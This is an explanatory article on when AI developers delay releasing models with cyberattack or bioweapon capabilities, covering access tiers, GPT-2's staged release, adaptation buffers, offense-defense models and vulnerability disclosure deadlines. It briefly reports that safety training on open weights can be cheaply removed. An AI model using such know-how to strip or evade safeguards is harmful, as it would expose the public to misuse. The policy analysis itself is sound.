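# Delaying the release of dangerous AI capabilities until safeguards exist

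## What is delayed, for whom, and until when

Companies that build large AI models usually spend some time testing a new model and fixing what they can before they open it to customers or publish it for download. On a few occasions since 2019, a developer has deliberately extended this period because its staff thought the model could help some users do serious harm. Holding back general access until safeguards exist is one response to models that can break into computer systems or assist with biological weapons.

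A developer can hold back a whole model or one of its capabilities, from everyone or from most people, until a set date or until some condition is met. Whether delay is a good response to a dangerous capability depends on these details.

### Dangerous capabilities, uplift and dual use

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would give attackers substantial help in causing severe harm, even if the capability also has good uses. Some definitions are wider. The one in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also includes political strategy, persuasion and a model's ability to spread copies of itself. The debate over delayed release is mostly about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

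"Substantial help" is measured against what a user could get from other available sources, and the help a model adds beyond that is called uplift. A recipe that any search engine quickly returns provides no uplift, however alarming it looks. One developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), includes this comparison in its thresholds. Its weapons threshold is "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Its cyber threshold is the same kind of uplift for someone with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, enough to discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them.

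Researchers measure uplift by giving one group the model and another group only the baseline tools. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a complex biological procedure, some with ChatGPT o1 and the internet and others with the internet alone. The pilot was too small to give a statistically significant result. Larger studies face a legal problem, because a realistic trial of weapons work could break the law or a treaty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers therefore often test harmless stand-ins, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Developers have had to make decisions without a firm measurement of uplift, and in 2025 several added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons.

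Most dangerous capabilities are dual use, meaning that the same skill can serve good or bad ends. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Help with such protocols would be useful both to a vaccine researcher and to someone trying to grow a pathogen for release.

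*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a second level of dual use, in which people can modify a system designed only for good purposes until it serves harmful ones. How easily they can do this depends on what the developer hands over.

### From internal use to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from closed to open, in place of a choice between the two. Four options cover most questions about delay.

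| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What the developer can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff and systems | All use | The whole model, at any time |
| Trusted access | Users the developer has vetted | Use by known people and organisations | Any user's access, any capability, or the model |
| Public access with model safeguards | Anyone who signs up | All requests, often from people it knows little about | The same, but from a far larger crowd |
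| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Nothing on copies that others run | Nothing that others have already copied |

Developers have the most control over a model when they use it only internally, though they could still lose that control if someone stole its weights. No theft of a leading model's weights was publicly known as of December 2025, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

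Trusted access and public access both rely on what Shevlane calls structured access, in which the user sends requests to a model on the developer's servers and never holds a copy. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The developer has to control both use (who may ask for what) and modification, because a user who can retrain the model can remove the controls on use. The main advantage of structured access is that the developer can switch off a capability that turns out to be harmful months after launch, whereas someone who has given away information cannot take it back.

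That advantage is limited because withdrawing access can't take back an answer the user has already saved or a software flaw the user has already found. Vetting can also fail because, as Solaiman points out, approved users can share passwords or screens, and gating becomes unreliable once they can download the model. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

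Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute its answers. Publishing them is the one step on the list that no one can reverse. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what the host of a model can do after launch: watch for abuse, limit how fast anyone uses the model, cut off accounts, update the safeguards, and retire the model. The developer can do none of these things to a downloaded copy. Download sites can remove a model, but this stops few people other than casual users. The refusals that a developer trains into a model do not hold up well either. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

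Open weights also have large benefits, because they let people run a model privately, adapt it to neglected languages and inspect it without the maker's permission. Solaiman treats the range from closed to open release as a tradeoff, in which tighter control limits harm but concentrates power in a few large companies. Any delay in moving towards openness prolongs that concentration.

In a staged release, the developer opens access in steps, to more people or with fewer restrictions, and can stop between steps. Stopping after a trusted-access stage is more useful than stopping after the weights are published, because the developer can still close the trusted-access programme. Published weights can't be recalled, so stopping at that point only holds back later models.

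### Which delay, and what would end it

A developer can delay a model's public release, its internal use or its training. Delaying public release keeps outsiders from using a finished model while the developer's own staff continue to use it, perhaps to build the next one. The longer this lasts, the wider the internal-public gap becomes, meaning the difference in capability between the models a developer uses itself and those the public can use. Delaying internal use leaves the finished model idle or confines it to testing. This guards against accidents in the developer's own work, but someone could still steal the weights. Delaying training means the capability does not yet exist at that company, so nobody can steal it, study it or use it for defence. An argument for one kind of delay often doesn't support the others. For instance, fear of malicious customers is a reason to delay public release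 but has little bearing on what staff may do with the model.

A delay also has an end. A developer that sets no date or condition for release, or sets a condition nobody can meet, is withholding the model permanently, even if it calls this a delay. Delaying and permanently withholding a model can both be reasonable. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which discusses open-weight models, recommends deferring release where safe access is not yet possible, and adds that a model that cannot be released safely "must not be released at all." Anthropic combined the two policies in April 2026. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but aimed to offer models of that class widely once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, according to the announcement quoted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026).

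A developer can release a model while still delaying most people's access to one of its capabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that certain risky requests to the earlier Fable 5 went automatically to a weaker model that lacked the skill to fulfil them.

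Whether another model or tool already gives an actor much the same capability as the one withheld depends on the task. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a rival model may be an adequate substitute for finding software flaws but a poor one for carrying out an intrusion.

The word "safeguards" is also ambiguous, and its meaning determines when the delay ends. Model safeguards are measures the developer applies to the model or the service: trained refusals, monitoring, and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block requests and answers they judge harmful. Outside defences are protections that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as patched software or the screening of DNA orders by the firms that synthesise them. A developer can build model safeguards itself, but outside defences depend on software vendors, hospitals, DNA companies and governments, many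 of which will not know that the developer is waiting for them.

The kind of safeguard a model needs depends largely on how the developer plans to release it. A hosted model with good classifiers might be safe to release while much software remains unpatched. Users can remove most safeguards from an open-weight model, so its safety depends mainly on defences outside the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists wider resilience against misuse among its priorities for open-weight models, on the ground that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public. A partial exception is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which the same document rates as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

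### The staged release of GPT-2

Commey treats the rollout of GPT-2 as the standard example of using time as a policy tool. OpenAI announced this language model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019. On familiar subjects, it could continue a prompt with a reasonable passage about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company withheld the full model, training data and training code, and published a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

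OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit who did so first while the field discussed what to do. It called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. The February version had 124 million parameters (OpenAI first gave the figure as 117 million). Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August. The full model came out on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). OpenAI could not withdraw weights once it had published them, so at each stage it could only choose whether to publish the next size.

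OpenAI used the time for research and gave outside partners early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, short of the 99.9% accuracy that OpenAI had earlier estimated a working system would probably need at least.

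By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the project, describes replications by a student in Munich and by students at Brown University. But Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds language models, and the Allen Institute for AI also adopted staged release, and as of OpenAI's August update nobody had published a model of GPT-2's full size.

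By November, larger models were public. OpenAI completed its schedule anyway, to give the field a test case of a full staged release. It had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it said it could not see every threat. The last step also looked small, since the credibility scores readers gave rose only from 6.72 to 6.91 out of 10 between the two largest versions. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the gradual process in an interview with MIT Technology Review but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted."

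The misuses OpenAI had feared from GPT-2 did occur about five years later, with better models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes the use of AI in phishing and influence operations as confirmed, and the security firms it quotes describe attackers increasingly using generative AI during 2024. GPT-2 is still weak evidence for or against delaying releases. If the model was too unreliable to be worth misusing, a nine-month delay could not have prevented much harm, and the quiet after its release is little evidence that releasing a model attackers wanted would be safe. Delayed release returned in 2026 for models that had already demonstrated offensive skill.

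## The argument for delay, premise by premise

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, it gave the model to about 50 industry partners so that they could strengthen their defences first. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* describes this programme, called Project Glasswing. The case for a decision like this rests on six premises:

1. The capability gives some attackers serious uplift.
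2. Release is hard to undo.
3. Without release, the capability reaches most attackers later.
4. Developers or defenders can do protective work in the meantime.
5. The extra time helps defenders more than attackers.
6. The harm avoided exceeds the benefits forgone.

If all six are true, the developer should delay general release, but only for as long as premises 3 to 6 stay true.

Any of those four premises can stop being true during the delay. A rival may publish an equivalent model. The patching may finish, or stall. Attackers may make better use of the wait than defenders do, and the benefits lost by withholding the model grow every month. A developer therefore has to justify each further month of delay. Justifying a permanent ban would be much harder, because it would require showing that nobody else will ever supply the capability and that no safeguard will ever be good enough.

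The argument also changes with the kind of protective work the developer is waiting for. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, describes "if-then commitments," under which a developer whose model has a certain capability must delay until certain protections are in place. In his main example, the trigger is a model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, with a substantial chance of success. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. If it can't do both, it should not deploy the model or even keep it. People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree to this rule.

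Under Karnofsky's rule, a developer delays release until its own safeguards work, and attackers still can't get the capability from that model after release, so it matters less whether time generally favours defenders. A developer that waits for outside defences expects attackers to get the capability eventually, so the value of the delay depends on what defenders do before then.

### Who gains from a release, and who can reverse it

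Some attackers gain nothing from a release. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use research but could not have discovered it themselves. An intelligence agency with its own expert hackers is above this zone, and someone who can't follow the instructions is below it. Ready-made attack code extends the zone downwards, because a novice can run it. A capable model that explains each step, or carries out the steps itself, probably extends it further.

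*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes treating advanced AI as a national security matter, gives the example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The cult had limited expertise, but in 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that AI could guide a similar group through designing a pathogen, finding the materials and dispersing it.

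Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that this makes bioterrorism an AI risk. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that information about bioweapons is already widely available online. In the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they add that an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and hands-on skill. If models add little to what a search engine offers, the argument for delay fails at its first premise. But the virology test on which o3 beat most experts covered troubleshooting laboratory protocols, which is closer to hands-on skill than to looking things up. Without a firm measurement of how much models help attackers, this premise remains better supported for hacking than for biology.

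A delay does not stop attackers who don't need the model. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging all attackers by the most capable ones, since many would-be attackers have far less talent and computing power than a state.

If a developer could fully reverse a release, waiting would gain little. The release of a hosted model is close to fully reversible. Lawfare reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration banned access to Mythos worldwide, then lifted the restriction at the end of the month. But published weights cannot be recalled, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to a bioweapon "cookbook" that anyone can exploit indefinitely once it is public.

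The harm has to be reversible too. A company can often restore a hacked server from a backup, but a pathogen keeps spreading after the developer has closed the account of the person who made it. So even when a developer can withdraw access to a hosted model, the harm from a biological weapon is hard to undo.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

How long withholding a capability delays attackers depends on how quickly the capability becomes cheap. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, starts from this point in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* and distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets.

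A policy with a frontier target applies to the most advanced models at any given time, whatever they can do. These models take more and more computing power to train, so few companies can build them and governments can keep track of those companies. A policy with a fixed-capability target applies to any model that reaches a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. The first model to reach that level may be extremely expensive, but later developers can reach it for much less money. Misuse is a fixed-capability problem because a terrorist needs only a model good enough for the attack, not the best one available.

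The cost of training a model to a given capability falls because developers find more efficient training methods and chips improve. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which took at least an estimated $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost. If the cost of a dangerous capability started at $100 million and fell at the same rate, by a factor of about 3.2 a year, it would be $10 million after two years and $1 million after four. The paper also cites an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 by 2024.

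Toner compares this with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective each year.

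Toner proposes using the time before the capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The buffer starts when the forecast becomes clear and ends when the capability is widely available. To lengthen it, developers can delay the end by keeping new frontier models private for months or years before anyone publishes an equivalent. Researchers can also bring the start forward by forecasting specific capabilities better, for instance through uplift trials. Toner thought the buffer for help with known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help.

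One developer can extend the buffer only until someone else supplies the capability. If it releases a model *d* months later than planned, and attackers could get an adequate substitute *r* months after the planned date, the delay adds *d* or *r* months to the buffer, whichever is smaller. A year's delay adds only five months if the substitute arrives after five, and nothing if the substitute already exists. Commey puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind comparable closed ones, although the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. Nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers take to find an adequate substitute. Commey therefore wants anyone who claims that a restriction provides time to name the groups it delays, list their substitutes and say what protection can be ready and by when.

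Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should disregard whether rivals are about to publish. If every laboratory published because another was about to, none would ever hold anything back, so they advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice where laboratories can coordinate, but a single developer who follows it when rivals are certain to publish can end up delaying without protecting anyone.

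The buffer is also useless if nobody does the protective work. Toner suggests measures such as helping infrastructure operators rework their security and stockpiling protective equipment, many of which don't involve AI. Governments may neglect this work even when they have time for it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the US executive can restrict AI companies on its own, whereas preparing hospitals, schools and power grids takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that focusing on keeping models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from upgrading cyber infrastructure. But withholding a model could also encourage this work, because it gives people a strong signal that they need to prepare. Just Security described Mythos as already forcing people to confront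 long-neglected security problems.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. Attackers might find techniques that suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. Overhauling the security of critical infrastructure might be extremely difficult. If several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic or geopolitical turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances." She also doesn't apply the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience adapting to new weapons in bad hands but none adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

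### Nonproliferation or resilience

Toner was replying to Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. They propose that governments track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, and that companies guard their model weights against theft and put safeguards and identity checks on the models they offer to the public. They also call for an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists.

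Proponents of delay argue that attackers have the advantage in both biology and critical infrastructure. Cures take longer to develop than pathogens do. Operators of power and water systems leave some software unpatched for years or decades, because the system must run without interruption or the software's maker has gone out of business. This patch lag is a reason not to release AI that can automate hacking to everyone, but it is also a problem for the argument for delay, because waiting six months doesn't protect a water company that won't patch its software for ten years.

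They disagree with Toner about how long controls can keep a capability from attackers (premise 3). They hold that restricting chips substantially limits what rogue actors can do, and cite a correlation above 95% between the computing used to train a model and its benchmark scores. This shows that more computing produces a better model, but not that a capability which needs a huge cluster today will still need one in three years. Toner's evidence of falling costs is more relevant to that question. But she overstates their position when she says they want to prevent the spread of misusable models indefinitely. They write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and that it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. Only the ban on publishing virologist models reads like a permanent rule.

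Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation and favour resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that a request to a model often contains too little context to show whether it is harmful. For example, a request for a persuasive email may not reveal whether the user is marketing a product or phishing for passwords. Email filters, browser protections and staff training work better against phishing, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Relying on restricted access also creates a single point of failure, because a society with no other defences is unprotected if someone leaks the weights or finds a much cheaper way to train the model.

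Toner could agree with most of this so far. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with her about whether holding a capability back favours defenders (premise 5). They argue that in cybersecurity it often favours attackers, because defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems before an attack, and a restriction takes this tool away from them while determined attackers train their own. Their example is fuzzers, programs that feed unexpected inputs to software until it breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, and they became core tools of defence.

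Project Glasswing partly answers this objection, because the defenders Anthropic selected got the model, but the objection still applies to defenders outside the programme. By 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had moved closer to Toner's position. They accepted that government evaluations before release could give defenders more time, and that restricting access might help in the short run. They also conceded that the internet had once given attackers a large advantage, when 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites, and that government action might have reduced the damage.

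They still think restrictions can gain a few months at most, and they object to governments taking lasting control over what companies may release. A company that briefly delays its own model avoids much of the objection to government control. The three positions still differ mostly on how long a restriction can last and whether a government should enforce it.

### Whether the extra time favours defenders

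Shevlane and Dafoe list the factors that determine whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. Publication helps attackers more if they would not otherwise have discovered the knowledge or got it from each other, and if they can understand and apply it. The same is true for defenders, but the benefit to them also depends on whether people are available to work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and whether it is practical to spread.

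Some fixes are much easier to distribute than others. The owner of a website can fix its code for all visitors at once. But when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Knowledge that helps attackers can also be of little use to defenders. As Shevlane and Dafoe put it, the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

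"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. The reason it gives is that AI misuse often exploits social habits. For example, criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone relied on people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can change.

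Shevlane and Dafoe wrote this in 2020, when the debate was about fake text and speech. By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, releasing a model that finds software flaws should favor attackers less than releasing a voice cloner, because defenders can patch the flaws. But releasing such a model is different from disclosing a flaw. A researcher who discloses a flaw has usually warned the software's maker first, whereas a public model lets anyone look for flaws that no maker knows about.

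The balance may also change as both sides get better at finding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled this for "zero days", flaws that an attacker has discovered and the defender has not. Suppose a system contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, both at random and independently. A flaw that both have found is useless to the attacker, so the average number of zero days left, for *A* and *D* no larger than *N*, is:

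zero days = *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

If a system has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 20, the attacker has on average 16 zero days, or flaws the defender has missed. If better tools let each side find 50, the average rises to 25. It falls back to 16 when each side finds 80, and to zero when each finds all 100. While both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so better tools help the attacker. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker has few left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

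The formula also shows why a head start could help the defender. If the defender finds 50 flaws while the attacker still finds 20, the attacker has 10 zero days instead of the 25 that a simultaneous release would have produced. If the public release then raises the attacker's total to 50, but the defender has already found 80, the attacker still has only 10 zero days. This calculation ignores how attackers might react to the delay, which game models of release timing are meant to account for.

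The model also assumes that programmers introduce no new flaws in the meantime, which makes the defender's prospects look better than they are. Another assumption, that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, favors the attacker, since two sides using similar tools would tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-run effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous for this kind of reason.

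The formula assumes that the defender neutralises a flaw as soon as it finds it, which is the most important simplification for a decision about delay. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving cyber defenders privileged access to AI, says organisations take from a few days to several months to apply a patch. They can sometimes protect themselves sooner by changing a setting or restricting network traffic. A better version of the formula would count only the flaws that defenders have closed, because finding a flaw does not reduce the attacker's options until the flaw is closed.

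Extra time can help attackers instead of defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* recounts that the US National Security Agency exploited a flaw known as EternalBlue from at least 2012, and that the fix came only in 2017. Until then, secrecy helped the party using the flaw. A developer that withholds a model from everyone risks the same result if an attacker already has an equivalent, because only defenders then go without one.

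### The benefits forgone

Delay also holds up uses that have nothing to do with attack or defence. Bernardi and colleagues note that removing a model's knowledge of virology could also hinder students and scientists trying to fight disease. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left benefits such as economic growth and scientific progress out of their analysis. Once those benefits are counted, a release could help attackers more than defenders and still be worthwhile overall.

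Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. A long restriction on a useful technology can do far more harm than anyone expects at the start.

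This premise is hard to quantify. Narayanan and Kapoor object to weighing benefits against drawbacks when estimates of catastrophic AI risk are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. A short delay is easier to judge because most of the benefits arrive later instead of disappearing. But the delay also postpones the harm, and it achieves little else unless the capability becomes less dangerous in the meantime. The case for delay therefore depends heavily on whether the protective work permanently reduces the harm.

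### A software flaw and a pathogen

The premises lead to different results for a software flaw that its maker can patch and for the design of a pathogen that has no vaccine or treatment.

| Premise | Patchable software flaw | Pathogen design with no cure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Serious uplift | Yes, for attackers who could not find the flaw themselves | Yes, if they can also do the laboratory work |
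| 2. Hard to undo | Yes, but the flaw becomes useless wherever someone installs the patch | Yes, and the design stays usable |
| 3. Later without release | Often only slightly, since others may find the same flaw | Probably much later, while few people could produce the design |
| 4. Protective work | The maker writes a patch and users install it | General precautions, such as protective equipment and DNA screening |
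| 5. Time favours defenders | Yes, if they know about the flaw | Only as far as general precautions improve |
| 6. Worth the cost | Usually, for a short delay | Yes for the design itself, less clearly for all help with virology |

Computer security researchers have long handled the first case by delay. They warn the software's maker, wait for a patch and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a patch often takes only weeks to write, and one of the students who replicated GPT-2 told them that the wait before publication is often about a month. The delay has a natural end because everyone can see when the patch is available. Unpatched systems remain exposed, but keeping the flaw secret for another year would help them little unless someone used that year to patch or replace them.

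The pathogen has no such end point. Some viruses, including HIV, have resisted every attempt at a vaccine. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for future work. They derive the turn in the defender's favour partly by assuming that a defender who makes the maximum effort can stop nearly every attack. Without a vaccine or treatment, that assumption probably fails, so their model gives no reason to expect the turn here, though it doesn't rule it out. Publishing the design would also do little to help defenders, since masks and DNA screening don't depend on knowing it.

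The case for withholding the pathogen design is therefore stronger than for withholding the flaw, but it is hardly a case for *delay*, because no foreseeable safeguard would make publication safe. Because costs are falling, one developer can't keep the capability out of the world forever, so governments would still need to use the time gained by withholding it to build general precautions.

The developer doesn't have to withhold the whole model for that long. It can open the rest of a hosted model to everyone once its safeguards reliably block help with such designs, much as Anthropic did with Fable. Hendrycks and colleagues would let virologists with a legitimate need use the blocked capabilities after the developer verifies who they are.

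## Why giving defenders the model first can reduce attacks

Security researchers who warn a vendor (the company or project that makes the software) about a flaw usually publish the flaw after a fixed period, commonly 90 days, even if the vendor has not fixed it.

Similarly, an AI developer can let selected defenders use a flaw-finding model before the public can. This defender-first window gives defenders a head start on every flaw the model can find, whereas a disclosure deadline covers only one flaw and one vendor.

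### Disclosure deadlines

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled how long a public body should wait before publishing a software flaw, when the vendor decides when to release a patch. The vendor pays for the patch, but its customers suffer much of the damage from an attack, so a vendor left to itself takes longer than is best overall. The threat of publication means that the vendor also loses by waiting. With no protected period, attackers learn of the flaw before anyone could have written a patch, and with an unlimited one the vendor has little reason to hurry. The best protected period is therefore long enough to write the patch but not much longer.

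Project Zero (2019), a Google team that searches widely used software for flaws, adopted deadlines after its researchers had spent over a decade letting vendors set the timetable. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never arrived. Under the team's *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to release a patch, and the team publishes the flaw's details 30 days after the patch, which gives users time to install it. If the vendor has no patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway, unless the vendor can finish within another 14 days. When attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets only seven days.

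By July 2025, Project Zero had counted 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline and had published only 95 of them without a patch. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another doubled how often it issued security updates. The team that set the deadlines reported these figures, and there is no comparison group. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without deadlines, so some of the faster fixes may have delayed others.

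In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied flaws that several vendors share. They found that a vendor's patching speed depended on both the number of direct competitors and the number of vendors in unrelated markets with the same flaw. A vendor in another market can't take customers away, but its patch can reveal the flaw to attackers, so the result fits the idea that disclosure makes vendors hurry, though the evidence is indirect. Faster patching also may not make software much safer overall. Landolt and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Eric Rescorla that found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws substantially improves software quality.

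### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

Private disclosure gives defenders a head start only if attackers don't already know about the flaw and are unlikely to find it before the vendor patches it. Users also need time to install the patch before attackers use it to find the flaw, which they can do by comparing the patched program with the old one.

AI makes it harder for defenders to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls Project Zero's own 90+30 timetable "clearly insufficient". Language models have made it more likely that several people, some of them malicious, will find the same flaw. They have also sped up turning a patch into an exploit (a working method of attack), and she considers zero a reasonable, though imperfect, estimate of the time this now takes. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure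 Deadline*, reports that the team will shorten its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a similar change three days after Project Zero's. The company will cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity, and to 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, attributes the change to the growing chance that others will find the same flaws.

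The two organisations differ over whether to delay publishing full technical details once a patch exists. Silvanovich thinks the 30-day wait has lost its purpose and can give users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* generally keeps a 30-day wait. If capable attackers can work out an exploit from the patch within hours, the wait does little to stop them, though it may still slow people who need written instructions.

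T. J. Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019) models what happens when a vendor's update both protects users and reveals the flaw. Each user decides whether the protection is worth the trouble of installing the update. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort, because such a hacker would have attacked anyway. The update greatly helps a hacker who would otherwise struggle to find a flaw.

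Landolt and colleagues start from the premise that as AI pushes the cost of finding flaws towards zero, keeping a particular flaw secret protects less and less. They argue that the advantage defenders can still have is a better model than the attackers', which the developer controls by timing its release.

### A race between an exploit and a patch

In "The Oracle's Gambit", Landolt and colleagues model this decision as a three-player Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a policy and the others respond to it. The developer first chooses a window, the number of rounds in which the defender has the new model and the attacker has only the previous one. The defender and the attacker then compete over one, two or three flaws. Each round represents seven days, and the game lasts 48 rounds, or about 11 months.

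In each round, each side can attempt one step on one flaw. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack in every later round. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The defender has more steps because a patch must also leave the software working. Shipping always succeeds, but every other step succeeds with a probability that depends on that side's AI model. A side that fails can try again in the next round.

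Users then install the patch slowly. In industry data, the average time to fix a flaw in the software sector is about 63 days, or nine rounds, so the researchers assume that about 11% of machines get the patch each round until all of them have it. An attack in a given round does one unit of damage if no machine has the patch, half a unit if half have it, and none once all have it. Releasing the patch also lets the attacker try to derive an exploit from it.

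The developer wants to limit this damage, but it also loses something by keeping the model private:

developer's payoff = defender's welfare − *c* × *W*

*W* is the length of the window in rounds, and *c* is the loss from withholding the model for one round. The defender's welfare is the negative of the sum of the expected damage and a small penalty for each action the defender takes.

### The average times

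If a step succeeds with probability *p* in each round, it takes 1/*p* rounds on average. Adding up the steps gives the average time to a working exploit or a shipped patch. Landolt and colleagues estimate that a player with Mythos Preview has a 31% chance per round of finding a flaw, a 26% chance of turning it into an exploit, a 31% chance of writing a patch and a 37% chance of testing it successfully. For a single flaw, if both sides have Mythos Preview:

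attacker = 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 rounds

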